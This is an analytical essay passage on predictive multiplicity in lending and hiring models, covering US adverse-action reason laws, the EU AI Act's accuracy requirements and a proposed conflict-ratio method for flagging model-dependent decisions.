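Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, US lenders must give a refused applicant the main reasons for the refusal. According to Black and colleagues, lenders have to defend how they make decisions only if they face a claim that the decisions disproportionately harm a protected group. A lender could therefore tell the coin-flip applicant that their income was too low, and this would be true of its model. The applicant would not learn that an equally accurate model would have approved the loan at the same income.

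Black and colleagues read these laws as an indirect attempt to prevent arbitrary decisions, and the legislative record of the 1970 act does mention "arbitrary information". Creel and Hellman instead explain the right to reasons by saying that reasons help people detect discrimination, correct false records and improve their next application. Reasons would be useful in these ways even if nobody had a right to a non-arbitrary decision.

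The European Union's AI Act may offer a more direct route. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and lending, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) argue that this requirement should cover performance for individuals. They cite Annex IV, which requires a system's technical documentation to include its accuracy for specific persons, and Article 13, which requires the instructions to cover performance for specific persons "when appropriate".

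Their quotations leave out important words. In both places, the Act refers to "specific persons or groups of persons", so a provider could argue that separate figures for men and women, or for different age groups, are enough. Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge that the Act doesn't specify which individuals to assess, and they present their method as one possible way to comply. Their proposal is reasonable, but the Act does not clearly require it.

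Under the proposal, a provider would supply several models of similar accuracy, and the institution using the system would run each new case through all of them. The *conflict ratio* is the share of models that give the minority prediction. If 20 of 100 models would refuse an applicant and 80 would approve, the ratio is 0.2, which corresponds to a self-consistency of about 0.68. The institution would send cases with a high ratio to a person. Frohnapfel and colleagues recognise that this last step goes beyond what the Act requires of such institutions.

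The method looks practical for simple models. On COMPAS, 500 decision trees trained in ordinary ways gave conflicting predictions for 48% of people, close to the 52% that an exhaustive search found with more than two million trees. But similar accuracy must be defined carefully. In the employment experiment, the researchers accepted any tree within 10 percentage points of the best one, which was about 78% accurate. A lender would hardly regard a model with 68% accuracy as equally good.

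An institution can use the ratio to see that a result depends on the choice of model, which is worth disclosing. But the ratio can't replace a test against real outcomes, because it is zero when models make the same mistake, as the Catalan prison models often did.

Providers have more time to decide how to comply than Frohnapfel and colleagues expected. When they wrote, most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026 or August 2027. An amendment, reported in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), has since postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.
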